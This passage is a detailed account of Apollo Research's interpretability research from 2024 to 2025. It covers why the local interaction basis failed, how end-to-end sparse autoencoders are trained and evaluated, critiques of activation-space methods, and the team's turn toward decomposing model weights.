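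Most of the remaining features were hard to interpret. Feature 105 responded most strongly to the first token of surnames and brand names, such as Ted Nugent and Tupperware, but also to text that did not fit this pattern. The strongest examples for feature 109 were mostly the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, along with surnames beginning with H, but neither pattern explained its weaker activations. The team worried that outliers dominated these strongest examples. Of three more features they picked at random, two had no clear interpretation, and the third had one only for its most negative values. PCA features were no more or less interpretable.

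The interactions also stayed dense, and the team found no modules. For GPT2-small, they removed as many edges as they could while letting the loss rise by up to 0.1, which lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 10%. They could remove 80 to 95% of the edges with either basis, and LIB's advantage was small and noisy. With 768 features on each side, two layers have about 590,000 possible connections, so removing 95% of them still leaves about 30,000.

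LIB was consistently sparser than PCA across the attention and neuron layers of Tinystories-1M. This may be because the model is smaller than GPT2-small, or because the team used about 20 times as many tokens for the Jacobian step. They chose not to repeat the GPT2-small experiment with more data because they thought that even removing 90% of edges instead of 80% would not allow a different kind of analysis.

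### Why it failed

The team thought the most likely problem was the assumption that a model's features fit into a basis. A basis has no more axes than the space has dimensions, so LIB can find at most 768 features at any point in GPT2-small's residual stream. If the model stores thousands of features in superposition, each axis must mix several of them. In the pentagon of five features in a plane, LIB could return only two axes.

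Bushnaq and colleagues had made this assumption on purpose. In their forum post, also titled *The Local Interaction Basis*, they explained that they wanted to start with the simplest version of the theory and to make a bet that did not depend on the same ideas as other research, most of which was then about superposition. They also conceded that they found the features from sparse autoencoders easier to interpret than LIB's.

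This explanation fits the results, though no experiment tested it in isolation. LIB succeeded on small networks with simple tasks, and the features it found in GPT2-small track position, which every token has. But the Jacobian step might also be at fault. For a single input, the singular vectors give the sparsest possible interactions, but LIB needs one set of directions for the whole dataset, and the team had not proved that its choice was the best. A direction that matters a lot for one token in a thousand barely changes an average over all tokens, so LIB would rank it low even without superposition. The independence assumptions and the neglect of synchronised neurons could have contributed too.

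A commenter on the forum post suggested softmax saturation as another cause. When one score is far above the others, small changes in the scores barely affect a softmax's output, so its gradients are close to zero even where that output is important. Someone replied that measuring gradients along a whole path, instead of at one point, had given similar results, and guessed that superposition was the real cause.

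In its first-year review, Apollo Research concluded that it had tried to scale the project to large models before it was sure enough about the toy models. In its Manifund application, it had given its early success on small models as the reason to move on to larger ones. Hobbhahn analysed early versions of LIB on GPT2-small well before the final experiments. The toy results that the team eventually published would have justified more caution, since the module search was unreliable and the purer features came from one model in five.

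More work on the same toy models would probably have exposed those weaknesses sooner. It would not have shown whether a basis is enough for a language model, because the toy networks did simple tasks and showed little sign of needing superposition. The team had to test a real language model to find that out, but could have done so with much less work on the rest of the method.

Apollo Research kept the theory and planned to connect it with sparse coding, the approach behind sparse autoencoders. Bushnaq's work on degeneracy also influenced the team's later attempt to decompose weights directly. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, names research on degeneracy as a direct inspiration.

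## May 2024: sparse autoencoders trained end to end

In the same month as LIB, Apollo published a new way to train sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the subject of its other line of interpretability research. Sharkey had the original idea and Braun led the analysis, working with Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, also at Apollo, and Jordan Taylor, of the University of Queensland and the research mentoring programme MATS. LIB had tried to drop directions that the rest of the network ignores, and Braun and colleagues wanted to do the same with SAEs, which can find more features than a layer has dimensions.

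### Large features and important features

An ordinary SAE, which Braun and colleagues call a local SAE, learns to rebuild the activations of its own layer with as little squared error as possible. They argued that this is the wrong goal because squared error depends on how large a feature is, whereas an explanation of the network should prioritise features that affect its output. They call a feature functionally important if it helps explain how the network behaves on the kind of text it was trained on.

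A local SAE can keep a feature that the network doesn't use and drop one that affects its output. Suppose that two features point in perpendicular directions. Feature X has a value of 10 when it is on, but no later layer uses it. Feature Y has a value of 1 and determines which of two words comes next. With a sparsity penalty of φ = 3, the SAE minimises its loss by reconstructing X at 8.5. This gives a loss of 27.75 (2.25 in squared error and 25.5 in penalty), compared with 100 if it left X out. Leaving Y out adds only 1 to the loss, and any attempt to reconstruct it adds more, so the SAE drops Y.

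Braun and colleagues conceded that this would not be a problem if activations were made up of a small, fixed set of features, because an SAE that minimised the squared error would find them all. They took feature splitting as a sign that real activations are not like this. A local SAE can keep using entries for finer and finer distinctions, and its loss contains no information about which of them the network uses. They suspected that this was why Samuel Marks and others, who had built circuits out of SAE features, found that much of the effect on the output passed through the reconstruction error, the part of the activations that the SAE fails to capture.

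They also found a real case at layer 10 of GPT2-small, where the direction along which activations vary most is almost exactly the direction of the first token's activation, an extreme outlier. At all other positions, the value along this direction hardly matters. When the team replaced it with the value from an unrelated text, the KL divergence from the original output was only 0.01, the lowest for any of the 30 highest-variance directions. A local SAE nevertheless reproduced this direction faithfully, and 593 of its entries formed a cluster pointing partly away from it. An SAE trained with one of the new methods had two entries in the same region.

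### The three losses

To train an SAE end to end, Braun and colleagues run the model on a text and record its output probabilities, *y*. They then run it again, but replace the activations *a* at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, *â*, from which the remaining layers compute new output probabilities, *ŷ*. They train the SAE to bring *ŷ* close to *y* while keeping the model's weights frozen. Alex Tamkin and others had earlier trained sparse dictionaries end to end, but had to retrain the model along with them to get adequate performance.

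The experiments compared three losses. In the notation used for the standard SAE, with coefficients *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, they are:

local: ‖*a* − *â*‖² + φ(*c*₁ + … + *c*ₙ)

end-to-end: KL(*ŷ*, *y*) + φ(*c*₁ + … + *c*ₙ)

end-to-end with downstream reconstruction: KL(*ŷ*, *y*) + φ(*c*₁ + … + *c*ₙ) + β/(*L* − *l*) × (sum over later layers *k* of ‖*â*⁽ᵏ⁾ − *a*⁽ᵏ⁾‖²)

Here *l* is the layer with the SAE, *L* is the number of layers, and *a*⁽ᵏ⁾ and *â*⁽ᵏ⁾ are the activations at a later layer *k* without and with the SAE in place. β sets the weight of the extra term. Below, a downstream SAE is one trained with this last loss, and a pure end-to-end SAE is one trained with only the KL divergence and the sparsity penalty.

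Braun and colleagues added the downstream term because a model can reach the same output in different ways. The SAE might learn a feature that triggers a later computation the model normally doesn't use, or uses for something else. Suppose one layer copies two numbers, 3 and 1, and the next layer adds them to get 4. If the SAE changes them to 0 and 4, the total is still 4 and the KL divergence is zero, although both copied numbers are wrong. The downstream term would add 9 + 9 = 18 for these errors, before weighting.

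The downstream term excludes the SAE's own layer, so the SAE can still discard variation there that has no later effect. But Braun and colleagues noted that the term might bring back some less important features, because it trains the SAE to reproduce later activations whether or not they affect the output.

### Results on GPT2-small

The main experiment used the residual stream of GPT2-small before layer 6, the seventh of its twelve layers, since numbering starts at zero. Each dictionary had 46,080 entries, 60 times the width of the residual stream. The team trained the SAEs on about 410 million tokens of web text, in 400,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, and varied the sparsity penalty.

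They judged each SAE by how much the model's cross-entropy loss rose with the SAE in place, by L0, and by the number of live entries (those that activated at least once in 500,000 tokens). The table shows three SAEs with similar increases in loss, and the training time for each type at this layer on one GPU.

| SAE | Loss increase | Active entries per token (L0) | Live entries | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
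| Local | 0.145 | 69.4 | 26,000 | 4 h 45 min |
| Pure end-to-end | 0.144 | 27.5 | 22,000 | 11 h 20 min |
| Downstream | 0.125 | 36.8 | 15,000 | 11 h 24 min |

Without an SAE, GPT2-small has a loss of 3.139 on the same text. An increase of 0.145 lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 13%, so none of these SAEs replaces the activations perfectly. For about the same increase in loss, the local SAE needs 2.5 times as many active entries as the pure end-to-end SAE. It needs 1.9 times as many as the downstream SAE, which does slightly better.

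For L0 between 50 and 300, both kinds of end-to-end SAE raised the loss less than 45% as much as a local SAE with the same L0. The downstream SAE's advantage was somewhat smaller among the sparsest SAEs. A downstream SAE with an L0 of 36.8 raised the loss by 0.124, which is 54% of the 0.228 increase from a local SAE with an L0 of 42.8.

Layers 2 and 10 gave similar results. At layer 10, the local SAE needed 162.7 active entries, the pure end-to-end SAE 62.3 and the downstream SAE 70.2. However, the local SAE had the smallest loss increase. The new methods also did better on Tinystories-1M, where the team mostly compared local and pure end-to-end SAEs.

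Extra training does not seem to explain the difference. Braun and colleagues trained the local SAE on twice as much data and, separately, with a dictionary 100 times as wide as the residual stream, but neither change helped noticeably. They also chose the general design of their SAEs to suit the local ones and used it unchanged for the others.

The smaller number of live entries is weaker evidence. Braun and colleagues found that raising the learning rate, the size of the steps taken in training, reduces the number of live entries for every type of SAE with little loss of performance. The downstream SAE at layer 6 had much larger gradients than the local one, so it may have fewer live entries partly because of how training went, not only because it needed fewer.

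The team also tested whether end-to-end training reduced feature splitting. They measured the cosine similarity between each dictionary entry and its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary, which should be high where a feature has split. The average was 0.04 higher for the local SAE than for the downstream SAE, and 0.166 higher than for the pure end-to-end SAE. They then mapped the features, placing similar ones close together, and read those in several regions. In one region, the downstream SAE had features for "by" and "from" in many contexts, whereas the local SAE had separate ones for "led by", "killed by" and "issued by". In another, the local SAE had 67 features that predicted words for starting a new idea, such as "Finally" and "Moreover", and the downstream SAE had three.

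The pattern did not hold everywhere. In a region mostly devoted to the marker between documents, the downstream SAE had 48 features and the local SAE had only two. Braun and colleagues chose these regions because they looked unusual on the map, so the examples don't show how common such differences are.

Training an SAE end to end took 2 to 3.5 times as long as training a local one. The ratio was highest at layer 2, because end-to-end training has to run all the later layers and send gradients back through them, while a local SAE needs the model only up to its own layer. In an October 2024 talk, Braun and colleagues gave slower training as the method's downside, but their experiments had also shown more serious problems, at least for the pure end-to-end SAE.

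### Different routes to the same output

The pure end-to-end SAE was much worse than the local one at reproducing the activations in every later layer, even though the final output was about as good. As the team had feared, the model with the SAE inserted seems to reach similar predictions through different computations, so the SAE's features might reflect computations that the original model does not carry out.

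Some of the error came from scale. At layer 6, excluding the first token, the pure end-to-end SAE's reconstructions were on average only 31% as long as the original activations, compared with 92% for the local SAE. Each layer rescales the residual stream before reading it, so the model can tolerate a shorter vector, but what later layers add to the shortened stream then counts for too much. When Braun and colleagues rescaled the activations and measured the error again, the end-to-end SAEs improved a lot, but the overall pattern of results stayed the same. The end-to-end SAEs also reproduced the direction of the original activations less accurately than the local SAE did.

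The downstream SAE largely fixed the problem in later layers, where its errors were very close to those of the local SAE. At layer 6, its reconstructions were only 56% as long as the originals, which might be expected because its loss does not include this layer.

A second problem appeared when the team retrained each type of SAE from a different random start. Two local SAEs learned similar features, and so did two downstream SAEs, but the pure end-to-end SAEs learned quite different ones. Many different dictionaries can evidently preserve GPT2-small's output almost equally well. If two training runs divide the same activations in different ways, at least one of them has not found the parts the model uses. Agreement between runs doesn't show that they have found those parts, since both could pick up the same pattern in the text.

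Braun and colleagues also raised an objection to their own method based on Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Researchers had used the increase in loss to judge SAEs trained on something else, and an SAE trained on the output will naturally do well on that test. Braun and colleagues replied that interpretability should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so it makes sense to optimise for that directly.

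This is a good reason to care about the model's output, but it does not make the increase in loss an independent check again. As Goodhart's law predicts, the pure end-to-end SAE does well on its target while the computation between the SAE and the output goes wrong. The downstream SAE has a similar problem, because its loss includes the later-layer errors that exposed the fault in the pure end-to-end SAE. Low errors there are therefore weaker evidence that its features are the right ones. Its consistency across random starts is more informative, because training did not reward that. Tests of whether people can understand the features and whether the SAE preserves particular abilities of the model are also more informative.

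### Interpretability scores and a grammar test

To check that the features were still understandable, Braun and colleagues scored them in much the same way as Cunningham and colleagues had. GPT-4 Turbo described each feature from five texts that activated it strongly, and GPT-3.5 Turbo predicted its activations on 20 more such texts. The team scored about 200 randomly chosen features per SAE. The table gives the downstream SAE's average score minus the local SAE's, with the 95% confidence interval in brackets.

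| Layer | SAEs with similar L0 | SAEs with similar loss increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.04) | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| 6 | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.05) | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.16) |
| 10 | 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.08) | 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.08) |

When the two SAEs are equally sparse, their scores do not detectably differ. When they preserve the output about equally well, the downstream SAE scores higher at layers 2 and 6, probably because it needs only about half as many active entries. The results support the claim that the better performance did not make the features harder to understand. But the test used only texts that activate a feature strongly, so it gives little information about weak activations, which had been the hardest to explain in LIB's features.

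The final version of the paper, which appeared at NeurIPS in December 2024, adds a test of subject-verb agreement, in which the model has to choose the right verb in sentences such as "The secretary near the cars has". The team measured how strongly the model prefers the correct verb to the wrong one with the SAE in place, on a scale where 0% is the result after ablating the whole residual stream and 100% is the original model's result. For example, if the original model prefers the correct verb by 4 and the ablated model has no preference, an SAE that leaves a preference of 3 scores 75%.

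The team tested four sentence patterns at three layers, and no type of SAE was consistently best. At layer 6, with similar L0, the pure end-to-end SAE scored between 101% and 107% on all four patterns, the local SAE between 89% and 100%, and the downstream SAE between 79% and 99%. The lowest score was 69%, from the local SAE at layer 10. The team then kept only the few most influential features at layer 6 and ablated the rest. The pure end-to-end SAE needed comparatively few features, but the downstream SAE needed no fewer than the local one.

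Braun and colleagues called the results inconclusive and thought that scores on single tasks might just be very noisy. Still, the results show that an advantage in average loss over all web text need not carry over to a particular task. The team favoured the downstream SAE, but the version that did best on this test was the one that changed with every random start.

### Are the features stronger levers?

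If end-to-end SAEs find the features that matter most to a model, pushing the activations along one of those features might be expected to change the output more than pushing them along a local SAE's feature. Daniel Lee of Harvard Medical School and Stefan Heimersheim of Apollo tested this in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (October 2024), using the SAEs that Braun and colleagues had trained on layer 6. They picked random features that were not active in a given text, added them to the activations at increasing strengths, and measured the KL divergence between the original and changed predictions over about two million tokens.

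Lee and Heimersheim first needed a fair comparison with random directions. Earlier work had pushed activations in directions drawn evenly from the whole space, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Heimersheim had previously tried to correct for this by pushing from the current activation towards a randomly generated one with realistic statistics. That partly subtracts the current activation, and subtracting it has an unusually large effect of its own. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two randomly generated activations, which doesn't involve the current one.

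Wes Gurnee had found that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction disturbs the output far more than a random change of the same size, and described the errors as pathological. Compared with the new baseline of more realistic random changes, the errors of the local SAEs at layer 6 were not unusually harmful, though the result varied between layers.

Lee and Heimersheim compared one SAE of each type, each with an L0 of about 30. Perturbing activations along the pure end-to-end SAE's features changed the output least. Small perturbations had more effect along the local SAE's features than along the downstream SAE's, and the gap narrowed as the perturbations grew. Features from all three SAEs had more effect than random directions drawn uniformly from the whole space.

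Lee and Heimersheim were surprised, and suggested that end-to-end features do worse because they are spread more evenly across all directions, including directions the model is less sensitive to. They cited the low similarity between neighbouring dictionary entries, which Braun and colleagues had presented as a sign of less feature splitting. Both interpretations could be right, since a dictionary with fewer near-duplicates is also more spread out.

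They also cautioned that it may be unfair to compare SAEs with the same L0, because an end-to-end SAE explains more of the model's performance with the same number of features. The test is also limited because it adds a feature to texts where it was absent, while end-to-end training rewards a feature for its contribution where it is present. The test therefore doesn't undermine the main result of Braun and colleagues, that end-to-end SAEs preserve the output with fewer active features, but it does weaken the idea that each of those features individually has a stronger effect on the model.

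### A short fine-tune instead

End-to-end training takes more computation than the times on GPT2-small suggest. Researchers often compute a model's activations once, shuffle them, and use them to train several SAEs. End-to-end training rules this out, because each SAE changes what the later layers receive. Karvonen (2025) estimated in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* that, for six SAEs at a model's middle layer, end-to-end training could take up to 48 times as much computation to run the model. He multiplied a factor of four for the additional passes through the model, two for running all the layers instead of half of them, and six for not sharing activations.

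Karvonen, an independent researcher, tried training SAEs in the ordinary way and adding the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens. The reconstruction error is 50 to 1,000 times as large as the KL divergence, so for each batch of text he scaled the KL divergence up to match it and averaged the two. If the reconstruction error were 200 and the KL divergence 0.5, he would multiply the KL divergence by 400. The average is then also 200, so the sparsity penalty from the first phase does not need retuning.

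Karvonen compared this short fine-tune with using both loss terms throughout training on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. Each SAE had about 65,000 dictionary entries and was trained on 500 million tokens in total. It kept only its *K* largest coefficients for each token, instead of using an L1 penalty. With *K* at 40, 80 or 160, the fine-tune did as well as full end-to-end training or better, in about half the time. With *K* at 20, the fine-tune did worse and had not fully converged. Across his experiments, it closed 20 to 50% of the gap in loss between the original model and the model with an ordinary SAE in place.

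Karvonen's result is not quite a test of Apollo's methods. He described end-to-end training as a combination of KL divergence and reconstruction error at the SAE's own layer, and neither loss proposed by Braun and colleagues includes that error. But his result bears on one of their main conclusions, that local SAEs must be learning features that are not the most important ones, which they inferred from those SAEs' higher loss. Karvonen found that a rank-two change to an ordinary SAE's weights captured more than half of the benefit of the fine-tune. Several other small corrections also worked, and combining them added little. So for the SAEs he tested, much of the recoverable loss seems to come from one simple error in otherwise useful features, which is easy to fix at the end of training.

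Braun and colleagues had suggested starting from a local SAE to save time, after finding that its features were fairly similar to those of the downstream SAE. Karvonen's results suggest that this is the sensible way to use their idea. The results leave open whether full end-to-end training finds something better, because his fully end-to-end SAEs did worse on several tests in SAEBench, a collection of tasks for judging SAEs. One test measures whether researchers can change a single fact about something, such as the country a city is in, without changing related facts. Another measures how well they can remove a misleading correlation from a classifier by ablating a few entries. The fine-tuned SAEs' results were mixed, depending on the type of SAE and the task.

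Karvonen offered two explanations for the low scores. The first is that training on whole texts puts related neighbouring tokens in the same batch, which may lead to worse features. SAEBench scores differed little when he fine-tuned with batches of 2 texts and of 32, but he did not repeat the comparison for SAEs trained end to end throughout. The second is that end-to-end SAEs may be closer to what the model computes, while the benchmark favours features that are neat and easy for people to interpret. A language model whose true features were known, like those Apollo wanted for its benchmarks in 2023, would help to decide between the two.

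## Mid-2024 to January 2025: why the team turned from activations to weights

End-to-end training gave SAEs a better training objective, but each SAE still described the activations of a single layer. By January 2025 Apollo's interpretability team doubted that this approach could work and had begun to decompose a network's weights instead. In *41 - Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025), a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Sharkey explained that he had kept noticing conceptual and practical problems with SAEs, while Bushnaq had been working on a theory that could support a different kind of decomposition.

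Many of the problems also appear in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review that Sharkey and colleagues released that January. Its co-authors included researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which both worked on SAEs, so the concerns were not unique to Apollo.

### Entries that come apart

If SAE entries were the basic units of a network's computation, they should not break into smaller meaningful pieces. Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and others tested this in 2024 by training a second SAE, which they called a meta-SAE, on the dictionary entries of the first. The meta-SAE split an entry for Einstein into pieces for scientists, Germany and famous people.

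Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a related fault. An entry that seems to have one clear meaning can fail to activate where it should, because a more specific entry already represents that meaning. Suppose one entry stands for words beginning with S and another for the word "short". Using both on "short" requires two active entries. If the "short" entry also points partly along the S direction, it can represent both meanings alone, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The S entry then stays inactive on "short", an exception nobody would guess from its description, and any monitor that relied on the S entry would miss "short" too.

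*Stitching SAEs of different sizes* reports, however, that larger dictionaries learn entirely new features as well as ones similar to those in smaller dictionaries. In the discussion of *Do sparse autoencoders find true features*, one participant argued that too much splitting is better than too little, because researchers can still trace circuits through split features. That is reasonable if the number of pieces stays manageable, which depends on the shape of the feature.

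### Circles and unexplained geometry

Joshua Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that language models represent the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months of the year around another. Each dictionary entry is a single direction, so an SAE needs many entries to cover a circle. Reconstructing every point on the circle to within 5% with one active entry per point takes 63 entries, although two coordinates describe each point exactly. The surface of a sphere takes at least 1,600.

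Jake Mendel thought the order of the days was the more important finding. In Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024), he imagined explaining an activation space to someone who must build a working copy from the explanation alone. If the SAE reconstructed the activations perfectly and every feature had a clear meaning, the explanation would list the features and add that their directions can be chosen almost at random, as long as they overlap little or reflect how often features occur together.

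The copy would contain all seven days, but not in a useful arrangement. A turn of 154 degrees moves any day three days forward if the days are in order around a circle, but no single turn does this if their positions are random. Mendel could also send the full table of directions, but he would not understand it any better than he understood the model's weights.

He suspected that researchers noticed circles first because circles are easy to plot and were already familiar from modular addition. Maps of SAE features suggested to him that such structure is common. He also warned against taking an SAE's success as proof of how a model represents things. If a space arranged sentences purely by meaning, a sentence about blue boats would lie near both sentences about blue things and sentences about boats. An SAE could find both clusters because the world contains them, even if the space had no "blue"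 or "boat" features.

Sharkey suggested to Filan that the directions for Einstein and Munich are similar because the network later has to apply the same "German" computation to both. Directions for animals would be similar for the same reason, and those for furry animals even more so. If he is right, the geometry is a by-product of the computations, and researchers should study the computations first. Sharkey cited no experiment that had tested this hypothesis.

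### Errors, attention and layers

Reconstruction error was another problem. In a test that Sharkey and colleagues cite, OpenAI researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of an SAE with 16 million entries. The altered model predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation used to train GPT-4.

The usual way of reporting such losses can make them look small. Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, used an SAE on GPT-2 XL that raised the model's loss from 2.88 to 3.06. The SAE counts as recovering about 97.5% of the loss because it is compared with ablating the activations altogether, which raises the loss above 10. But the typical probability of the correct next token falls by 16%. Conmy and Nanda did not think this SAE was especially good.

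Attention was harder, because a network may share one computation among several attention heads. Sharkey had worked on this with Chris Mathwin, Keith Wynroe and Felix Biggs, all from the MATS programme. They could make some progress by adding an SAE in one place and, in another, a transcoder, which is a sparse network that imitates what a layer does to its input instead of rebuilding the layer's activations. Sharkey found the result conceptually unsatisfying and wanted a method that would work unchanged on any architecture.

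A network may also spread a computation across several layers. An SAE at a layer in the middle then decomposes partial results, which may have no clear meaning.

### Features of the activations, features of the model

In January 2025 Apollo researchers brought these worries together in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*. They argued that methods that study one layer's activations in isolation tend to find features of the activations, which are patterns that help describe the activations themselves. Researchers want features of the model, which are the units the model uses in its own computations.

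Like Braun and colleagues, they pointed out that activations can contain patterns the model doesn't use. If a model receives pairs of numbers that always fall on some complicated curve, but treats the two numbers as unrelated, the curve still appears in its activations. Training data reflects far more facts about the world than a model can learn to use, and many of these will also show up as patterns in its activations.

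An SAE can also capture the right information but divide it into features the model doesn't use. Suppose that a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and that its later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE can describe an object with one entry ("red square") or with two ("red" and "square"). The sparsity penalty favours the single entry, so the SAE learns four combined entries that the model never uses. If each input instead had three active features of each kind, combined entries would need nine active at once and separate entries only six, so the SAE would learn separate ones. In both cases the SAE learns the sparser description, which may not be the one the model uses.

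The post's other main example is a small network that approximates *x*². A version with two neurons shows the difficulty:

*x*² ≈ ReLU(*x*) + 2 × ReLU(*x* − 1)

For *x* between 0 and 2, this is exact at 0, 1 and 2. The output is the first neuron's activation plus twice the second's, so it depends on the activations only through their component along (1, 2). But if *x* is spread evenly over the range, the activations vary most along a direction close to (2, 1), which is what PCA would return. The direction (1, 2) can't be identified from the activations alone.

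In a layer where 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions, with ten neurons for each function, every neuron helps compute 20 functions on average. Perhaps only one direction in each group of ten neurons matters, and the output weights show which one. An SAE could find many other directions that almost make sense, because they would be active on related inputs.

One reader tried the *x*² example and recovered the right direction by applying PCA to gradients instead of activations. The local interaction basis had used gradients for a similar purpose. Because gradients describe how the output responds, the reader's fix supports the claim that activations alone are not enough. The Apollo researchers had already said that end-to-end SAEs and transcoders use some information beyond activations, but they doubted that the existing versions solved every case in the post.

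Another reader thought the title went too far. The reader argued that an SAE with entries for "red square" and "red circle" has found redness and squareness in a form that people can understand, and that researchers can add up the effects of the two red entries later. An Apollo researcher answered that the same defence would cover raw neurons, which represent the activations with no error. This shows that containing the right information is not enough, but it does not refute the reader's point, because raw neurons rarely correspond to concepts that people recognise. The researchers agreed that they had no conclusive argument, and said that was why they had written "may be doomed".

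### Many small networks in one

In October 2024, Bushnaq and Mendel had already given a positive reason for studying weights. Their *Circuits in Superposition* describes how to build one large network that does the work of many small ones, as long as only a few of them are needed at a time.

A network with nine neurons is enough to show the main trick. The neurons form a three-by-three grid, and the network has twelve tasks, each of which is to apply a ReLU to its own input. Each task uses three neurons in a line, with one task for each of the three rows, three columns and six diagonals (four of which wrap around the edges). Each neuron handles four tasks, and no two tasks share more than one neuron. A task's answer is read by averaging its three neurons.

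If only the top-row task is on, with an input of 3, its three neurons each hold 3 and their average is 3. The other two rows read 0. Each column and diagonal shares one neuron with the top row, so it reads 1 as interference. If the left-column task is also on with an input of 3, the shared corner neuron holds 6, both tasks read 4, and no other task reads more than 2. A later layer that ignores readings of 2 or less would still pick out both active tasks, but with values of 4 instead of 3.

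Bushnaq and Mendel's construction uses the same redundancy on a larger scale, with many copies of each small neuron. The small networks must tolerate some noise, and the errors from shared neurons vanish as the large network grows. The main remaining limit is that the small networks' directions in the residual stream overlap, so each network picks up parts of the others' inputs.

In the grid, a single neuron responds to four unrelated tasks. The weights are easier to separate, because the table of weights is the sum of twelve smaller tables, one for each task. Bushnaq and Mendel suggested that the weights of real networks might also be a sum of parts, and that a suitable optimisation could recover those parts.

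The number of small networks that fit in a large one depends on the large network's number of weights, not neurons. Suppose each small network has ten neurons per layer and uses ten dimensions of the residual stream, while the large network has 1,000 of each. If every small network had its own neurons and dimensions, 100 would fit. But each weight matrix has 1,000,000 entries in the large network and 100 in a small one, so the ceiling is 10,000, before logarithmic factors and constants reduce it.

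Every operation takes some minimum amount of information to specify, and the weights have to hold that information. A network therefore cannot store more operations than it has weights, even though it can represent more features than it has dimensions. Bushnaq and Mendel described this limit as an absence of superposition in parameter space.

In the comments on Apollo Research's announcement of its first weight-based method, Bushnaq argued that requiring the parts to add up to the original weights limits feature splitting. A transcoder that imitates a layer can keep getting sparser by adding entries. For example, if the layer passes points on a circle through unchanged, a transcoder can use 63 entries that each copy one short arc. As weight matrices, those 63 pieces would add up to 31.5 times the original map, so a decomposition that has to match the weights cannot use them. Bushnaq expected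 a well-tuned method to return one two-dimensional part instead.

The construction proves that such networks can exist, but Bushnaq and Mendel doubted that real ones work in exactly this way. Some of the mathematics was also wrong. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (June 2025) explains that the errors grow too much over several layers, and changes the construction to fix this. *Rotations in Superposition* (December 2025) describes a test with hand-written weights, and a comment on it gives the working range as *T*(*d*/*D*)² below 0.004, where *T* is the number of small networks and *d* and *D* are the widths of the small and large ones. If that threshold held in the example above, the large network could run at most 40 small networks, fewer than the 100 that fit side by side. Superposition would fit more small networks than placing them side by side only if the large network was more than 250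 times as wide as the small ones.

Trained networks may not learn the solutions that theorists construct. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studied a toy network that learned to compute logical ANDs of its inputs. The network learned a dense solution, whereas theoretical constructions usually rely on sparse weights to limit interference.

### SAEs in the wider field since 2025

Some of the best evidence for SAEs came from using their features to change a model's behaviour. Conmy and Nanda used an SAE to decompose a vector that earlier researchers had added to GPT-2 XL's activations to make its text angrier. A single anger feature, which made up 16% of the summed activations on the relevant token, worked better than the whole vector. When they decomposed a vector for weddings, the features they could interpret worked much worse than the original. The anger result suggests that SAEs find at least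 some patterns the model uses, but the wedding result shows that the interpretable features can miss much of what makes a vector effective.

In March 2025 Anthropic published attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers replaced part of the model with transcoders that can write to several later layers, then traced how the features affected one another on a particular prompt. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph linked the prompt to the answer, Austin, through features for Texas. This answers much of the complaint that SAEs find features without showing how the model computes with them.

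It does not answer all of Apollo's objections. The graphs held attention patterns fixed, so they could not explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. They also described a substitute for part of the model. Sharkey told Filan that transcoders depend mainly on activations, which makes it harder to be confident about what a model would do in other situations. In his view, the weights are what generalises. Bushnaq and others later wrote in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that their weight-based method could decompose attention layers.

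The same month, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results from using SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) beat classifiers that used SAE features, including on unfamiliar kinds of request. The team made SAE research a lower priority. In December 2025 it announced a turn to "pragmatic" interpretability, which starts from concrete safety problems and measures progress on them instead of aiming for a complete account of a network.

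DeepMind's results support Apollo's doubts about SAEs but not its remedy. Both teams were disappointed by SAEs. Apollo's researchers looked for a more faithful decomposition, while DeepMind moved away from full decomposition as a goal. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, called this an awkward time for the field, which had more and more successes but still had to answer people who dismissed it.

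Researchers still use SAEs. In *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained them on a model that reconstructs three-dimensional objects. Across 53,000 objects, they found that the features behaved more like switches between discrete states than like continuous quantities. Even Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* concludes that they can, although each feature covers only part of a curved structure and researchers have to combine features to see the whole.

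### Which problems weights may share

Decomposing weights does not remove the dependence on data. In *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*, Heimersheim had asked for features that are a property of the weights and can be recognised without the full dataset. Apollo's first weight-based method does not meet this standard, because it runs the network on examples to determine which parts matter. Sharkey thought this was unavoidable, since what a network does depends on its inputs. He hoped a good method would give the same parts for any large enough sample of the training data, but expected it to fail on unusual enough inputs.

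The geometry problem could return as well. Sharkey conceded to Filan that very simple computational units might have unexplained relationships of their own, though he thought this would still be an improvement on SAEs. He also accepted that some networks may be impossible to split into parts. If a network that does modular addition uses all its mechanisms on every input, the method may return the original network as a single part.

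A reader of *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* raised a problem that better decompositions cannot solve. Someone who knows every weight of a classifier that separates A from B knows nothing about its safety unless they also know what A and B are. Researchers would still have to work out which inputs make the network use each part, much as they do with SAE features.

Memory was the most immediate obstacle. The first version of Apollo's method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, stores a full-sized copy of the network's weights for each part of the decomposition. Splitting GPT2-small's 85 million weights into 10,000 parts would mean storing 850 billion numbers, so Apollo first tried the method on toy networks whose mechanisms it already knew.

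## January 2025: attribution-based parameter decomposition

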